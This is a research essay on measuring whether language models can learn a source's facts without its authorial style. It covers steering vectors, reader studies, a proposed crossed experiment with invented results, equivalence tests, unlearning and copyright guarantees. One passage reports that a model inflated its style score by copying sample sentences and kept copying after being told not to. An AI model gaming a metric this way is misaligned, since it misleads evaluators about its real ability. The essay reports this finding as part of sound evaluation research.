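If a direction in a model's activations represents a style, adding it should make the model write in that style. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) built such vectors for an author's tone, perspective, structure and use of figurative language. For each aspect, they had a model rewrite a sample of the author's writing with the same content but the opposite of that aspect. The vector was the difference in average activations between the sample and its rewrites. They combined the four vectors and used the result to rewrite other people's texts in the author's style.

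The quality of such a vector depends on the rewriting. Tran and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate which aspect of the text had changed most in each rewrite. The intended aspect changed most in 98.5% of rewrites for vocabulary, 93.5% for tone, 50.5% for figurative language, and only 25.5% for structure. Rewriting an argument's structure usually changed its wording and tone more than its structure. The vectors also shared a large component, which may represent the author's general style or just the tendencies of the model that did the rewriting.

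Successful steering shows that a model can produce something closer to the style, but not that it learned the style in training, because the vector comes from a sample supplied afterwards. It is still a problem for a developer who wants to remove the model's ability to imitate, whether the style came from training or from the vector. Failure is harder to interpret because the vector may be a poor one.

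The study also found that a system can get a misleadingly high style score by copying the sample or by training on the measure itself. On Reddit posts, a simple prompt to imitate the sample scored 0.85 on LUAR, compared with 0.66 for steering, but its output reused many of the author's words. Its overlap with the sample, measured by shared word sequences, was 0.59, compared with 0.04 for steering. TinyStyler, a competing system that uses the CISR embedding to guide its writing, beat steering on that embedding by 0.79 to 0.68. But people who compared outputs from the two systems preferred steering in 61.6% of the judgments that were not ties. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the figure was 71.2%, which gives the same winner but overstates the margin.

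### Human readers

Human judgments are flawed too, and they depend heavily on who is reading. Chakrabarty and colleagues had 28 expert readers, all trained in creative writing, and 516 college-educated general readers make the same comparisons between an AI's excerpt and a trained writer's. An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI's excerpt.

| Comparison | Truer to the author's style: experts | Truer to the author's style: general readers | Better written: experts | Better written: general readers |
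|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI | 0.16 | 1.06 | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| AI fine-tuned on the author | 8.16 | 16.65 | 1.87 | 5.42 |

General readers saw no difference in style between the prompted models and the trained writers, while experts saw a large one. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on style in the prompted comparison was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.58 among the experts. Researchers who asked only general readers might have concluded that prompted models could already imitate style as well as trained writers.

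After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's imitations, and the preference held for 29 of the 30 authors. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning taught the models something readers recognize as style. It is less clear how much readers were responding to the author's style and how much to the absence of a chatbot's. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and before fine-tuning the experts had marked down the excerpts that looked most like AI writing. Readers also compared each AI excerpt with a trained writer's imitation, not with the author's own work. The odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that experts found the model more convincing than a trained writer in 450-word excerpts, not that they couldn't tell it from the author.

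Gupta and Ishihara came closer to that stricter standard, but they scored the imitations automatically, and the people imitated were ordinary product reviewers. On LUAR, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. The researchers set the pass mark at 0.26, the distance that best separated the two groups. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5%, and the other four models passed at most 1.5%. These results match the expert readers' judgment that prompting alone imitates people badly, although the models and authors were different.

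Much of Gemini's pass rate comes from the copying described earlier. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched sentences in the samples, compared with 58 such matches between the two halves of the reviewers' own work. Telling Gemini not to copy only reduced the number to 690, and its pass rate went up.

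## Designing a test of the separation

To show that a model learned a source's facts or skills without its style, researchers need an experiment that rules out two other explanations for the model's scores. A high style score can come from copied sentences, and a high quiz score can come from familiarity with a type of document. Separate studies already contain the parts of such an experiment.

### Crossing invented facts with two styles

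The test has to use invented facts, so that no model has already learned them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o generate a fictional event, expand it into a sheet of details, write documents from the sheet and then write questions about the documents. They scored models only on questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document.

A test of style could start from two sets of fact sheets, one about invented northern bridges and one about invented southern ones. Each set also needs an invented skill. For example, northern inspectors count the dull notes along a beam, count any beside a joint twice, and close the bridge if the total reaches seven. Southern inspectors follow a different rule.

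Two writers, the bridge-builder and a parish clerk, then each describe both sets. The clerk writes, "Vessey Bridge, if I read the parish books rightly, opened in 1911, and leans, as barley leans after rain, by a hand." Both styles should have habits of wording, sentence structure and order. The builder doubles words, writes in fragments and always puts the warning before the method, while the clerk puts the method first. Rewriters often keep a text's order, so a test that counted only words could miss style that survives the rewriting.

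This gives four collections of text, and researchers train separate models on each. If $R$ is a model's score on questions about the northern bridges and $B$ is how closely its writing resembles the builder's, then

$$\text{fact effect} = R(\text{north, builder}) - R(\text{south, builder})$$

$$\text{style effect} = B(\text{north, builder}) - B(\text{north, clerk})$$

The first line deals with a problem that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found, which is that scores also rose on events that were not in the training data. A model trained on the southern bridges gets the same practice with this type of document, so subtracting its score removes the benefit of that practice. The two models in the second line learned about the same bridges, so the subject cannot explain a difference in style.

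### Training matched models

Each collection needs three versions: the originals, paraphrases of them, and auxiliary views such as textbook chapters and forum answers. Another group of models trains only on general text. All the models should start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps. Kirchenbauer and colleagues filled 5% of each batch with invented documents and the rest with ordinary web text. When invented documents made up 50% or more of the batch, their models seemed to memorize them verbatim without a period of learning anything more general.

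The models should also be trained on the same number of tokens about the bridges. This can require repeating the originals more often, which might itself do harm. Lee and colleagues checked for this in their study of 36 documents by removing the extra repetition. The model trained only on auxiliary views still did best on factual multiple choice, scoring 0.399, against 0.389 for paraphrases and 0.380 for originals.

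Every version should name its author. Otherwise a model trained on paraphrases could fail to write like the builder only because it never learned who wrote the text. The rewriter should come from a different model family than the models in training, to reduce the risk that it passes hidden preferences to them. The rewriter's visible habits will appear in the rewritten versions of both writers' texts, so they should largely cancel out in the style effect.

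### Four outcomes

The test of fact recall should use questions that share as few phrases as possible with any version of the text. It should include both open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

A new task can test whether the model can use what it learned. For example, the model might have to say which of two bridges is older, or apply the inspection rule to a beam that no text describes. If the beam has five dull notes and two of them are beside a joint, the total is seven and the bridge should close.

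**Verbatim recall.** The model gets the opening of an original passage and has to produce the next 50 tokens. Models can sometimes complete text they never trained on, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues note, so the models trained on the other collections serve as controls.

**Style.** To test default style, researchers ask for ordinary writing on unrelated subjects and mention no author. To test imitation ability, they name the builder and say what to write about. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* used seven short, neutral descriptions of content and asked for each one in every author's style, which often took authors outside their usual subjects. The descriptions should be brief. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions that kept the original excerpt's sentence order, which is reasonable for training an imitator but would reveal the excerpt's arrangement in a test.

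A second version of the imitation test supplies samples of the builder's prose. Capable models can learn the style from the samples alone, so only a difference from controls given the same samples is evidence about training. When Wang and colleagues imitated everyday authors' emails, a program placed the right author among its top five guesses 69% of the time. The rate fell to 36% when the samples matched the subject of each new email.

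### Reading the results

The numbers below are invented. The style gap is the style effect on a 100-point scale, with a 90% confidence interval in brackets. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to ignore any gap smaller than 5 points.

| Training text | Facts in new wording | Rule on new beams | Passages recited | Default style gap | Requested style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text only | 2% | 3% | 0% | none to compare | none to compare |
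| Originals | 46% | 31% | 38% | 31 (28.5 to 33.5) | 44 (39.1 to 48.9) |
| Paraphrases | 55% | 38% | 1% | 9 (6.5 to 11.5) | 18 (13.1 to 22.9) |
| Auxiliary views | 68% | 62% | 0% | 1.5 (−1.0 to 4.0) | 4 (−0.9 to 8.9) |
| Auxiliary views, brief training | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0.4 (−2.1 to 2.9) | 0 (−4.9 to 4.9) |

Suppose that models trained on the other set of bridges score 5% on the facts and 3% on the rule.

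The test detected the builder's style in the models trained on the originals, which shows that the test works. If those models had shown no gap, the small gaps further down would be uninformative.

Paraphrasing failed because, although it removed the wording, the whole interval for each style gap lies above 5 points. Auxiliary views succeeded for default style, since the models learned the facts and the rule and any remaining gap is probably too small to matter. Their effect on imitation ability is inconclusive because the requested-style gap could be zero or nearly 9 points.

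The briefly trained models pass both style tests but learned almost nothing, so they are not evidence of separation. A model that passed both style tests and scored 68% on facts but 3% on the rule would have learned the facts without the style, but would not have learned the skill.

An organization with a house voice also needs to compare each model's default style with that of the models trained on general text. The builder-derived and clerk-derived models could write alike because both write like the rewriter.

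### Testing for the absence of a difference

An ordinary significance test would give the same result for both style gaps for auxiliary views. The default gap is 1.5, with a standard error of 1.5, and the requested gap is 4, with a standard error of 3. Neither gap is twice its standard error, so neither is statistically significant, but it would be careless to conclude that the style had gone in both cases. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns psychologists against this inference. Training fewer models increases the standard error, so a researcher could "prove" the absence of style by training very few. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to claims that compressed models are nearly as good as the originals.

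Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researchers choose a margin $m$ in advance and assume that the true gap is at least that large, in one direction or the other, until the data show otherwise. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, declares the models equivalent if the gap $d$ and its standard error $SE$ satisfy both

$$\frac{d + m}{SE} > 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{m - d}{SE} > 1.645$$

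This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie between $-m$ and $m$. For the default gap, the two ratios are 6.5/1.5 = 4.3 and 3.5/1.5 = 2.3, so that gap passes. The requested gap fails because its second ratio is 1/3 = 0.33.

Four times as many models would halve the standard error of the requested gap to 1.5. If the gap stayed at 4, its interval would run from 1.5 to 6.5, which excludes zero but still crosses the margin. If the gap fell to 2, the interval would run from −0.5 to 4.5 and the models would pass.

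Models can also pass an equivalence test when the interval for their difference excludes zero. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared people's ratings of two models that adjust sound. The ratings differed by 0.115 on a 5-point scale, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The interval lies above zero but within the margin of 0.25, so the study counted the models as equivalent.

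Researchers should justify the margin, because a wide one makes almost any results count as equivalent. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. For style, researchers could find the smallest gap that expert readers reliably notice and set the margin below it. Alternatively, they can report the tightest margin their data would support, so that readers can apply their own standards. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did this in a study of what models can report about their own computation. In the invented results, that margin is 4.0 points for default style and 8.9 for style on request.

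The standard error has to reflect differences between training runs. Ten thousand answers from one pair of models would measure that pair very precisely and say little about how the next pair would turn out. Suppose that the style gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 6 points. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true gap is zero, the standard error must be no more than

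$$\frac{5}{1.645 + 1.282} = 1.71$$

which takes $(6/1.71)^2$, or about 13 pairs. That is affordable when fine-tuning small models, but hardly anyone could afford to pretrain 26 large ones.

### Retraining on a few samples

A model may keep traces of a style that its answers don't show. One way to look for them is to train each model briefly on the builder's letters about gardening and measure how fast it picks up the style. Suppose models trained on general text need 40 letters to reach a given style score, and models trained on the originals need 4. If models trained on builder-derived views need 38 and those trained on clerk-derived views need 39, the builder-derived views probably left little of the style in the models. If the models trained on builder-derived views needed only 15, they would have learned more of the style than their answers showed.

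*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) used a similar measure on image classifiers. A model retrained without the forgotten data was the slowest to relearn it, scoring 44.9. The unlearned models mentioned with it scored between 4.3 and 30.8. A model that never saw the data is therefore the natural standard.

Without such a control, retraining can create the evidence it is meant to detect. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on some of a set of questions about fictitious authors. The model had been released before the questions existed, but the training substantially improved its answers about authors it had never read about. Someone who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might have concluded that it still remembered those authors. Feng and colleagues also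 found that models usually relearned from fewer samples when the format matched that of the unlearning data, so the letters should be equally unlike every version of the training text.

The form of the samples can also bring back facts. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the full names of some fictitious authors. With one unlearning method, further training on other facts about the same authors did not restore the names, but a few steps of training on questions about different authors did, because those questions had the same form ("What is the full name of the author born in...?"). Letters in the builder's style might bring back the builder's facts or sentences in the same way, so researchers should repeat the other tests after retraining.

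Yoon and colleagues also made the comparison fair by fixing the number of training steps and scoring the model after each one. An earlier benchmark had trained on each dataset for one pass, which gave the larger datasets more steps. With the new method, most of the apparent advantage of on-topic text disappeared.

### Comparing activations before and after

Fine-tuning also changes how a model processes text that has nothing to do with the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 random web texts before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens:

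$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \big[ h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x) \big]$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the activation in the model's middle layer at token $j$ of text $x$. The researchers translated the average into related words. When they also added it to the model's activations as a steering vector, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data in format and general content.

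An AI agent given this information tried to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. It identified the general purpose of 91% of them. An agent that could only question the models identified 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

In the crossed design, researchers could subtract the clerk-derived model's $\bar{\delta}_j$ from the builder-derived model's. The facts and the rewriter's habits should mostly cancel. If steering with the difference produced commands and fragments, the builder-derived model had learned some of the builder's style.

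Finding no trace would be much weaker evidence, because mixing in ordinary text can hide it. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer identify what the models had learned. In most of the models tested, the added text impaired learning much less. The bridge experiment would use 19 times as much general text as invented text, so its traces could be very faint.

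Newer tools may be more sensitive. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token, and can find a training objective hidden among normal-looking data. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns activation differences into descriptions, using neutral prompts so that the prompt cannot supply the answer. These studies looked for topics, secret words and bad behaviour, which are probably easier to recognize than one writer's prose.

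### Models whose training data are unknown

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial chatbot with the builder's books left out, but they can measure how it writes by default, how well it imitates the builder, which facts it can state and which passages it can reproduce. If it reproduces a long passage verbatim, that is strong evidence that those words appeared somewhere in its training data.

The origin of a style or a fact is much harder to establish. Wei and colleagues inserted texts into Hubble's training data at random. They point out that without this randomization, researchers can't easily tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it appeared often or because it is simple.

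Famous authors are the worst cases for such a study. A model could learn Hemingway's style from quotations in reviews, school essays about his short sentences, and decades of parodies and imitations. A good imitation therefore does not prove the model trained on his novels, and removing them from the training data would not remove the style. A poor imitation also proves little, since the developer may have trained the model to refuse to imitate authors, or a different prompt might produce a better imitation.

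Little-known writers have fewer imitators, and they could run their own experiment. A writer could invent several pairs of pen names with distinct styles, toss a coin for each pair to decide which name's work to publish online, and keep the other's private. If later chatbots imitated the published names' styles better, the coin tosses would rule out most other explanations. If they did not, the crawlers might have missed the pages.

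### Near access-freeness

Some researchers want a mathematical guarantee instead of an experiment. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed near access-freeness, which compares a model $p$ with a "safe" model that had no access to a particular copyrighted work $C$. The model is $k$-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt $x$ and every possible output $y$,

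$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)} \le k$$

(This is the strictest version. Another limits the average of the same quantity.) Adding up the outputs that make up any event $E$, such as "the answer is substantially similar to $C$", gives

$$p(E \mid x) \le 2^k \cdot \text{safe}_C(E \mid x)$$

If $k$ is 10, the real model can be at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe one to produce any given output. This is a strong limit for a 50-token passage. If the safe model gives each correct token a probability of 1/16, its chance of producing the passage is $2^{-200}$, and the real model's is at most $2^{-190}$.

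The limit hardly restricts short facts. If the safe model guesses the correct date for Vessey Bridge, 1911, one time in 100, the real model can give it every time. The limit need not restrict style either. If the safe model writes in fragments in one answer out of 20, the bound on the real model's probability of doing so is about 51, which has no effect because no probability exceeds 1. Vyas and colleagues also define $C$ as a single work, because copyright does not cover an artist's style, so a safe model for one of the builder's books may have been trained on all the others.

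Their simplest method for meeting the definition splits the data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and trains models $q_1$ and $q_2$ on the halves. The combined model is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A passage that only one model memorized almost disappears. So can a fact from only one source, even though the definition would permit it. Suppose $q_1$ answers "1911" 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 99 other years, while $q_2$ gives all 100 years the same chance. The combined model says "1911" only 9% of the time. The builder's style would survive if each half contained some of the books.

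*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies the version based on averages to models that are already trained. The safe model is a small one trained only on openly licensed text. As a stronger model writes, the method mixes the two models' predictions, keeping the result within a budget for divergence from the safe model and saving any unused budget for later tokens. In tests on 16 copyrighted novels, this closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models while keeping the text nearly as fluent and factual as the stronger model's. The result is encouraging for learning facts without wording, but the copying scores measured only shared wording, so the effect on style is unknown.

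### What the guarantee misses

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee covers only one answer at a time, so if each answer may reveal a little about the training data, a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of it, however small $k$ is.

A single prompt can also be enough to make the method that splits the data reproduce a work. Cohen imagines a training procedure that stores each work with a description of its ideas and outputs the work when given that description. Only one of the two models has stored the work, but the other has some tiny chance of writing it. The work is then the only output that both models could produce, and dividing by $Z(x)$ raises its probability to 1. The method still meets its formal guarantee because $k$ can vary with the prompt, and here $k$ is enormous. This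 procedure is artificial, but it shows that the definition alone does not prevent copying.

Cohen's alternative compares what a user would produce with a model trained on the work and with a model that was not. If a user would be very unlikely to copy the work with the second model, they should also be unlikely to copy it with the first, however many prompts they use. Cohen proves that differential privacy, a way of limiting the influence of any one training example, can guarantee this if no copyrighted expression appears in more than one example, a condition that few large collections of text would meet.

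Legal scholars object to the very idea of comparing a model with a safe one. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue that the comparison is too strict in some ways, because copyright law lets people use a work's facts and ideas, and sometimes its expression, as in parody. They argue that it is also too lenient, because protected expression can reach a model through other works. If reviewers quote the builder at length, a model trained without the builder's books may still recite those quotations, and the guarantee would then let the real model recite them too.
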